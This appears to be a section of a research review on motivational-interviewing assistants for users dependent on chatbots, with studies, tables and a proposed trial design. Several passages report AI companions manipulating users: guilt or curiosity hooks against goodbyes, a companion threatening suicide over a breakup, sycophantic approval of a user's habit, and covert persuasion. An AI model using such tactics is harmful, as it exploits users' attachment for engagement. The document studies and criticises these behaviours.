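On these measures, a language model can score higher than an experienced counsellor. In *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models*, Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2026) tested ten models available by mid-2025. Each model read a counselling transcript up to one of the counsellor's turns, then wrote its own reply. On 96 written examples, eight models were fair or good on all four measures. The researchers then tested the best three on 34 real sessions from an addiction clinic in Bengaluru, India.

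| Real sessions | Psychiatrist | Three best models |
|---|---|---|
| Complex reflections | 39% | 96% or more |
| Reflections per question | 1.2 | 2.8 to 8.7 |
| Median words per reply | 7 | 27 to 46 |

The psychiatrist's share of complex reflections is just below the MITI manual's threshold for "fair", while the models' share is nearly twice the threshold for "good". In one session, a patient with an alcoholic father said that he hadn't smoked or drunk until he graduated, because he was more into sports. The psychiatrist said "Okay." Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that he had made a very conscious choice to go in a different direction from his father. Under the MITI, the model's reply counts as a complex reflection and "Okay" earns no credit, though it may have been all the patient needed. Jha and colleagues accept that the MITI's scoring method may partly explain the models' lead, and they call the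 models' share of complex reflections unnaturally high.

A more serious limitation is that the patients never responded to the models. After each reply, the transcript continued with what the patient had said to the psychiatrist, so a model's misunderstanding never affected the rest of the conversation. Jha and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-4o held 45-minute conversations with actors and scored 2.5 for technical skill and 2.7 for relational skill, both below fair. That study used a simpler prompt, which may explain some of the gap.

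Teferra, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Large Language Model Responses With Human Therapists in Motivational Interviewing*, used the same frozen format with GPT-4o mini, a small 2024 model. They compared its replies with 3,706 therapist turns from 154 sessions in a public collection of online demonstrations, role-plays and real counselling. They measured how similar the replies were in meaning to the therapists' turns (0.29, where 1 is identical) and had a model judge how well each reply fitted (0.72 out of 1), rather than grading the replies with the MITI. The two measures were uncorrelated (−0.01). Neither is much evidence of quality, because the researchers didn't check how a reply taken from the wrong conversation would score.

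The examples of poor matches are more useful. In many of them, the therapist was clarifying something, asking a direct follow-up question or closing the session, while the model kept responding with empathy and reflections. This would be a problem in an assistant talking to Ines, whose conversation should end once she has a plan.

The scores also fell slightly as sessions went on, which Teferra and colleagues take as a sign that the model may struggle to stay coherent. The average drop was 0.0005, apparently per turn, or about 0.01 over a typical session of 24 turns, which is too small to notice. But the model always saw the therapist's earlier replies instead of its own, so this test could hardly detect a gradual loss of coherence.

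The Toronto smoking counsellor talked with 106 real smokers. Ali and colleagues report that 98% of its remarks were consistent with MI, compared with 92% in a set of good human demonstrations. But it made only 1.3 reflections per question, while the demonstrations had 2.3. The smokers rated its empathy 42 out of 50, while nurses in another study averaged 46. In live conversation, then, the more likely fault is asking too many questions.

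### Prompt, workflow or fine-tuning

The simplest way to build the behaviour is to describe it in a single prompt, as Ali and colleagues did. They began with a short instruction, and clinicians read the conversations it produced with simulated smokers and with colleagues playing smokers. Early versions talked too much, made assumptions about how much the person smoked and rushed into planning, so the team rewrote the prompt to correct each fault. They also used separate copies of the model to check for harmful replies and for signs that either side was trying to end the conversation.

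A staged workflow divides the job into smaller tasks. In *Structured Large Language Model Workflows for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change*, Shenoi, Li and colleagues (2026) built a coach called Aimi on Llama 3.3, an open model. For each message, Aimi checks whether the conversation is ready to move from engaging to focusing, evoking or planning. It then selects a technique that suits the stage before writing a reply.

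Eighteen adults in Singapore each chatted by text with Aimi, with a novice human coach who had taken a 10-hour course and a two-day refresher, and with a scripted agent that offered answers to click on. One expert scored the transcripts using a version of the MISC. The table gives the medians.

| | Aimi | Novice coach | Scripted agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflections per question | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
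| Complex reflections | 67% | 50% | 0% |
| Open questions | 90% | 61% | 50% |
| Remarks consistent with MI | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Client change talk | 91% | 73% | 67% |

Aimi did about as well as the novice, scoring significantly higher only on open questions and change talk. The change talk result is weak evidence, because the participants were pretending to be inactive and two thirds of them already exercised enough. The expert rated both 4 out of 7 overall, which is average. An assistant can listen poorly while avoiding every forbidden behaviour, and even the scripted agent scored 100% for consistency with MI, so the smoking counsellor's 98% is less impressive than it seems.

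Participants' ratings of the three coaches did not differ significantly, but some found Aimi irritating. One said that it "repeated my sentences all the time". Another asked for a suggestion and got one phrased as a question. A higher reflection-to-question ratio would not have pleased the first person, and the second needed an answer.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it on examples. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 rewrite about 2,000 Chinese counselling conversations in the style of MI, then trained three small open models on the rewritten versions. Researchers played clients in 30 conversations with these models, and two graduate students used the MITI to compare these conversations with 30 human MI sessions.

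The models' technical scores (3.9 to 4.0) were about the same as the counsellors' (3.9). But only 24% to 31% of the models' reflections were complex, compared with 37% for the counsellors, and they made 1.1 to 1.3 reflections per question, compared with 1.4. The models also persuaded without permission two to four times per conversation, compared with 1.6 times for the counsellors. Because the counsellors' sessions had about three times as many exchanges, the models persuaded roughly five to eight times as often per exchange. This difference did not show in the overall ratings. One model scored 4 on all four ratings in every conversation, which suggests that the raters were not making fine distinctions.

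Neither study shows that the extra work helped. Shenoi and colleagues didn't compare Aimi with a single prompt, and Hu and colleagues didn't use the MITI to score their models before training. A developer should start with a carefully revised prompt and add stages only if transcripts show a fault that the prompt can't fix, such as planning too early. Fine-tuning makes the most sense for a small model that doesn't follow long instructions well.

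### Simulated clients

Developers can test an assistant on simulated clients, like the ones the Toronto team used, before real people talk to it, but simulated clients tend to be too agreeable.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* with 83 simulated smokers based on people who had talked to the Toronto counsellor. The ordinary version of each client had access to its whole profile from the start and could mention any of it. The stricter version revealed at most one new fact per turn, and only when the counsellor asked for it. It would not discuss next steps until it had expressed both sides of its ambivalence and then produced enough change talk, and it could refuse to continue. The table shows how often each counsellor got the client to commit to a next step.

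| Counsellor | Ordinary clients | Stricter clients |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately confrontational | 89% | 0% |
| Toronto counsellor (single prompt) | 94% | 23% |
| Same prompt, with guidance at each stage | 100% | 99% |

A test that a confrontational counsellor passes 89% of the time can't reliably tell good counselling from bad. The stricter clients separated the three counsellors clearly, but partly because Zhu and colleagues had programmed them to resist anyone who broke the rules of MI. This stricter test therefore measures whether a counsellor follows the theory, not whether the theory is right. The guided counsellor also received the same signals that the simulator used to decide when the client was ready to move on, so its 99% score is not good evidence that workflows beat prompts.

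Even the stricter simulated clients invented facts in 47% of their turns, compared with 7% for real smokers by the same measure. The most useful simulated users for testing how an assistant handles dependence would be difficult ones: a user who says "just answer", one who is perfectly content, and one who agrees with everything but doesn't change their behaviour.

### When one model grades another

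Trained coders are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use a model to do the scoring. Its scores can agree fairly well with people's. In the social media experiment, GPT-5.1's ratings correlated with experts' at 0.72. When Ali and colleagues checked their automated coder against four people on ten transcripts, agreement beyond chance was 0.68 out of 1 for the counsellor's remarks.

Average agreement can hide serious mistakes, however. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-5.2 gave the confrontational counsellor 3.94 out of 5 for cultivating change talk when the clients were agreeable, and 1.06 when they were strict. The counsellor persuaded or confronted clients about 0.7 times per turn in both cases. GPT-5.2 seems to have credited the counsellor for the clients' enthusiasm, although coders following the manual should rate the counsellor's efforts. An assistant with eager users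 could score highly for the same reason.

In that study, GPT-5.2 also played the counsellor and the client. In Toronto, GPT-4o both counselled the smokers and coded the transcripts. A model may well miss faults in conversations it would have written itself, so a different model is a safer grader.

Rare behaviours need separate checks. If an assistant confronts the user in 10 replies out of 1,000, a grader that never flags confrontation will still be correct on 99% of them. Developers should ask trained people to code a random sample of conversations, then report the grader's agreement with them separately for each behaviour. They should also mix in some conversations they know to be bad, including one in which the assistant lectures a user who cheerfully agrees. If the grader rates that conversation highly, its other scores are not very reliable.

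The MITI also leaves out several things that matter with a dependent user. A grader, human or model, can check these with plain yes-or-no questions:

- Did the assistant answer the request before mentioning the habit?
- Did it take no for an answer?
- Did the user, and not the assistant, write the plan?
- Did the assistant stop once the plan was clear?

### Fidelity is not benefit

A perfect score on all of this would show that the assistant had followed the method, but not that Ines now sends messages without checking them. Venkat Bhat, senior author of the comparison with human therapists, points out in an interview published by the University of Toronto that "sounds supportive" is not the same as "safe and effective therapy".

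Even for human counsellors, the link between fidelity to the method and results is weak. In the social media experiment, the persuasion interviewer would have lost marks on the MITI, but it reduced reported use the most.

Developers should still measure fidelity, because without it they can't interpret a disappointing trial.

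## Watching for harm and testing on the assistant's own users

An assistant can follow MI faithfully and still do harm. Ines might find the conversations about Leo so comforting that she has more of them, or she might stop asking and feel lonelier. Fidelity scores would show neither outcome, so developers have to decide which harms to look for and then run a trial large enough to find them.

### Empathy can deepen the bond

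MI depends on empathy and acceptance, which also help attach people to chatbots. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School argues in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) that AI companions attract unusually strong attachment because they respond, seem to empathise, validate feelings, don't appear to judge and are always available. A counsellor offers most of this for an hour at a time, whereas an assistant using MI could offer it whenever Ines opened the app.

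*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI. One woman told her companion that she gave up easily when things got hard. It replied that backing away "isn't weakness" and was very smart. After that, she trusted it more and asked for its judgement more often.

That reply was poor MI because it expressed approval of the habit instead of showing Ines that the assistant had understood her. A reflection such as "You're disappointed that you gave up" would have shown understanding without approval. Using such reflections and keeping the conversation short are the best ways to reduce the risk, but they don't remove it. Ines may feel understood either way, and feeling understood could be what brings her back. Developers should check whether people who have had an MI conversation start personal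 conversations more often in the following weeks than similar users who never had one.

Reminding Ines that she is talking to a machine probably won't protect her. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions, which a model had classified as probably written by teenagers. Some of the writers knew the AI was artificial and still felt guilt, obligation or grief.

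### Reflections can endorse a false belief

Delusions are the extreme case, but ordinary mistakes can cause trouble too. If Ines writes that Leo finds her cold, the reflection "Leo finds you cold, and that hurts" states her guess as fact. "You're worried that Leo finds you cold" is just as sympathetic and leaves the question open. The assistant can then ask what Leo has said.

People don't reliably notice when an agreeable AI is wrong. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory, and it changed beliefs substantially in both directions. People who heard the case for the conspiracy found the model more collaborative than those who heard the case against it,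 and trusted AI more afterwards.

Telling the model to give only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracies, and correcting its claims afterwards reversed their effect. Both measures are worth copying, though these models were arguing rather than reflecting users' statements back to them. An accuracy instruction may not prevent a bad reflection, because "Nobody else understands you" accurately repeats what the user just said. Transcript graders should look specifically for reflections that leave out "you feel" or "you think".

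### Whether the assistant should state its aim

Steering becomes manipulation when it works only because the user hasn't noticed it. How much this should worry designers depends partly on how persuasive AI is, and it is very persuasive in a single conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports that AI shifted attitudes by 12.9 percentage points, compared with 7.3 for expert human persuaders. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, 1.9 points of the AI's effect remained and the humans' effect was no longer detectable.

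Hidden persuasion seems to be much weaker than open persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the open conversation.

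A designer would therefore probably gain little by hiding the aim of an MI conversation. But the result doesn't show that covert steering is harmless to a dependent user. Economic policy may come up rarely in everyday chats, whereas the user with the shirts raises the relevant subject 20 times a day, and an assistant could add a nudge to every answer.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) report in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* that stating the aim has a drawback. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Some saw no notice, some saw a label saying the content came from AI, and some saw the label plus the chatbot's instructions.

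| What people saw | Rise in support for the policy, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The label made no difference, presumably because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. The instructions halved the effect. People who had read them argued back more and rated the chatbot as colder and more manipulative, though they were no angrier.

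An assistant helping Ines should lose less by being open than the chatbot in the experiment did. The instructions in the experiment revealed that the chatbot had been told to hide its goal, which would make most people suspicious, and the goal was a political campaign's. Ines has said she wants to stop checking her messages, so the assistant can say, "You wanted to cut down on this, so I'll ask about that. Tell me if you'd rather I didn't." The experiment doesn't show how people react when the stated aim is their own. Still, if the assistant could help Ines only by hiding what it was doing, it should leave the subject alone.

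Users may also object less than a designer would expect. Geoff Tomaino's *From People to Prompts* (2026) describes experiments in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as the best time of day to exercise. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they came from a person. Those who knew they were talking to an AI argued back less, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change its mind, and were persuaded more. This isn't settled, since Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite another study in which it made little difference whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human.

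Counsellors can tell they are pushing too hard when clients start defending the habit, which is called sustain talk. If Tomaino is right, the assistant loses this warning, because a user who thinks argument is pointless may type "ok" and close the app. An assistant should therefore not treat a lack of sustain talk as agreement.

### Goodbyes, and who profits from a longer chat

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) lists time spent, message volume and return visits among the figures that companies have an incentive to maximise. An MI conversation that goes well can raise all three.

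The conflict is easiest to see when a user tries to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, said goodbye 200 times to each of six companion apps. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then sent a line such as "I think I'll log off now". On five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used guilt, neediness, curiosity or a similar appeal to keep the user from leaving. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did this, so the practice is avoidable.

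The researchers then tested the tactics on 1,161 American adults. After a 15-minute chat, each person sent a goodbye and got one of six replies. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| A plain, friendly goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| "I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in role-play | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
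| Demanding an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Saying that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

Curiosity explained much of the effect of "one more thing", while the other replies worked partly by making people angry enough to answer. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in three quarters of them the person said again that they wanted to go.

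The most effective reply was also one of the least offensive, which should worry anyone designing an MI assistant. Open questions encourage people to keep talking, and "Before you go, what made today easier?" is decent MI that works much like the hook in the experiment. When a user says goodbye, the assistant should say goodbye and ask nothing. Developers can check this automatically, but only in conversations that contain a farewell, which made up between 12% and 23% of the chats in three sets that De Freitas and colleagues examined.

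In Chen and Hiniker's interviews, the same tactics appeared in long relationships. Six of the 16 participants had ended theirs. When one woman told her companion she wanted to break up, it threatened to kill itself. Another user had modelled that companion on a mentally ill character from a book. After the app's farewell message, another woman began to doubt her decision to delete it. Others described companions that followed every remark with a question, even after the user had said they felt better. Interviews with 16 volunteers, mostly recruited from online communities, can't show how common these tactics are. General-purpose assistants may also behave better than romantic characters, though a few of the participants' partners were assistants such as ChatGPT.

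A company can't remove its interest in continued use, but it can stop that interest from shaping the conversations. It should not train or reward the MI behaviour on session length or return visits. Shi and colleagues want regulators to require something similar for all emotional support from AI. People outside the company should also analyse any trial, because if the method worked very well, people would use the assistant less and the company would lose revenue.

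### When the assistant pulls back

Reducing reliance can hurt users, especially when the company makes the change rather than the user. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports a study of 54,861 Reddit posts around two updates. In February 2023 the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play, and in August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which many people found colder than GPT-4o. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Some people wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else".

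*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 such changes on 19 platforms. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal feelings increased on Reddit immediately afterwards. Several of these increases were larger when the change removed more of what sustained the relationship, or when the company gave people less help with the transition.

These studies probably exaggerate the effect of a typical update. Except for changes that cut people off from their companion altogether, Do's team included only changes that had provoked documented complaints. Both teams measured what people wrote, not their mental health, and people who post about a chatbot are likely to care about it more than most users do. Even so, a developer should not try to cure dependence by suddenly making an assistant brisk or having it refuse requests. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot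 Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) notes in its review of earlier research that abrupt refusals can themselves cause distress.

MI avoids most of this, because the assistant stays as friendly as before and the user decides how much to cut down. Kelly, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, recommend giving notice, tapering support and ending with a conversation about what the person has learned. They suggest drawing on MI, among other methods, but nobody has yet tested their plan. Giving notice does have some support. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which people felt less loss when warned before an immersive AI interaction ended, particularly if they were strongly attached.

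Kelly and colleagues also point out that losing a supportive AI most harms people who have little other support. Ines has Leo and her sister, but a user whose friendships have collapsed should find another source of support before giving up the AI. The assistant can ask about that while they make the plan.

*The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026), based on the same 16 people, reports that some described the relationship as a drug they could not quit, and that people who had left often went back. A trial that stopped measuring after two weeks would count some of those who later went back as successes.

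### What trials of prolonged use have found

Few experiments have followed people through weeks of chatbot use. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one, a joint trial by OpenAI and MIT. The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text or one of two voice modes, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

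The four main outcomes were loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. People who talked to the chatbot for longer each day ended up worse on all four, even after the researchers allowed for their earlier scores. But people chose how long to talk, so heavy use may have been a result of a bad month rather than its cause. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly overall, and the researchers say holidays or the season could explain both changes.

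The comparison between topics is more relevant to MI, which is a personal conversation. People assigned personal topics ended up very slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but also very slightly less dependent. The researchers adjusted these differences for time spent chatting, which depended on the topic, so the results are less reliable than those of a plain randomised comparison.

But Shi and colleagues also report that, in the same trial, after 28 days of discussing personal topics, people's preference for taking personal problems to a human had fallen by 10.3% and their preference for an AI had risen by 11.6%. When people chose their own topics, the figures were 5.4% and 9.5%, and with impersonal topics there was little change. A person can evidently start to prefer an AI's company without feeling dependent on it. If Ines stops checking her messages but begins to take her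 worries about Leo to the assistant instead of her sister, a dependence questionnaire might miss the change.

A smaller study in 2024 also separated attachment from dependence. According to Suh and colleagues, who later followed up the participants, Chandra and colleagues asked 89 people to talk to an AI for at least ten minutes a day about subjects such as stress and personal struggles. Another 60 used AI as they normally would. After five weeks, the first group felt more attached to the AI and thought it more empathetic, but self-reported dependence had not measurably risen in either group. With groups of that size, a comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a standardised mean difference of about 0.47, so a small rise in dependence could easily have gone undetected.

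Prolonged use can also benefit people. De Freitas's 2026 paper cites a six-week study in which students with a wellness companion felt better than students without one. It also cites a study in which daily texting with a chatbot relieved loneliness less than daily texting with a randomly chosen student, though the human pairs had met briefly beforehand. Whether a chatbot looks helpful or harmful depends a great deal on what people would have done without it.

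### A trial with four arms

None of these experiments tried to reduce dependence. A developer could run a trial that does, with adults who have complained about relying on the assistant and agree to take part. The trial would randomly assign each account, not each chat, to one of four arms for 12 weeks.

| Arm | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Usual answers | Answers every request and says nothing about the habit |
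| Break reminder | Answers, and mentions a pause once the user nears their usual number of requests for the day |
| Plain advice | Answers, and once a week suggests choosing first and asking only if stuck |
| MI | Answers, offers one short MI conversation, then follows the plan the user made |

The reminder counts requests across the day because one based on session length would never reach the user with the shirts, whose visits last a minute each. The trial includes the reminder and the advice because either might work as well as MI with less effort. The company should also keep the same model running throughout, since an update halfway could upset people in all four arms.

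The trial needs several outcomes, because a user can improve on one and get worse on another.

- **Logged use:** the number of requests of the kind the user complained about, in weeks 9 to 12. This is the main outcome. Messages about the habit count too. A monthly question about other assistants would catch people who had simply moved.
- **Dependence:** a questionnaire, plus the question about failed attempts to cut down that Suh's team left out.
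- **Wellbeing:** mood, loneliness and confidence in deciding alone.
- **Human contact:** how often the person talked to friends or family about something that mattered, and whom they would go to with the next problem.

Developers could measure loneliness, dependence and problematic use with the questionnaires listed in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), which would let them compare their results with those of the OpenAI and MIT trial. Checking again after six months would show who had relapsed.

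### How many people the trial needs

The number of people needed in each arm depends mainly on the smallest effect worth detecting. For two groups of equal size, it is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

where *d* is the SMD. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false positive, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. An SMD of 0.15 is a sensible target because it is close to what MI usually achieves (one or two fewer questions for someone who asks 20 a day). The top of the formula comes to 15.68, and 15.68 / 0.15² is 697, or about 700 people per arm. If 15% drop out, the trial has to start with 697 / 0.85 = 820 per arm, or 3,280 in all.

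| SMD to detect | People per arm | With 15% dropping out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 174 | 205 |
| 0.15 | 697 | 820 |
| 0.08 | 2,450 | 2,882 |

Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed. The effect in the last row, 0.08, is the medium-term difference that the Cochrane review found between MI and other active treatments. A trial with 820 people per arm could show that MI beats usual answers, but it would probably miss a difference that small between MI and plain advice.

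Adjusting for each person's recorded use before the trial would reduce the number of participants needed. If earlier and later use correlate at 0.7, the number falls by about half, to roughly 355 per arm. This works for logged use, but less well for questionnaires whose scores fluctuate.

Recruiting more users at the start makes up for the users lost to dropout, but it does not correct the bias that results if users annoyed by MI stop answering surveys. Usage logs largely avoid this problem, because the company can count the requests of anyone who still has an account and has not withdrawn consent.

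Recruiting enough participants would be hard. In the earlier example, about 90 of 10,000 users complained about their reliance on the assistant. At that rate, the trial would have to draw on about 364,000 users if everyone who complained agreed to take part, and 3.6 million if one in ten did. Only large providers have enough users to run it, and they also have the most to lose from the result.

### When to stop

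Stopping rules should be written before the trial begins, and a committee from outside the company should apply them. If a participant asks the assistant to drop the subject, becomes distressed or mentions danger, the assistant should stop the reminders, advice or MI and continue to give ordinary help. The participant should stay in the analysis, because leaving out everyone who reacted badly would hide the harm.

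The committee could review the whole trial's results once 200 people in each arm had finished four weeks. It would pause any arm that did worse than usual answers by an SMD of 0.2 or more on dependence or wellbeing. At that size, the standard error of an SMD is about 0.1, so chance alone would produce a gap that bad only about 2% of the time. Three arms and two outcomes make six comparisons, which raises the risk of at least one false alarm to as much as 14%. That risk is acceptable if a pause means reading transcripts and interviewing users, not cancelling the trial.

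The committee should not stop the trial early just because MI seems to be working. In the social media experiment, most of the initial gain in motivation disappeared within two weeks, so a trial that ended at the peak would mislead anyone relying on its results.

The committee should review every serious event individually, because averages can't reveal rare cases of serious harm. Even if none of the 820 people in the MI arm came to serious harm, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 270, and an assistant with a million dependent users could then harm thousands. If the company later offers MI more widely, it should do so in stages and keep a group on usual answers for comparison.
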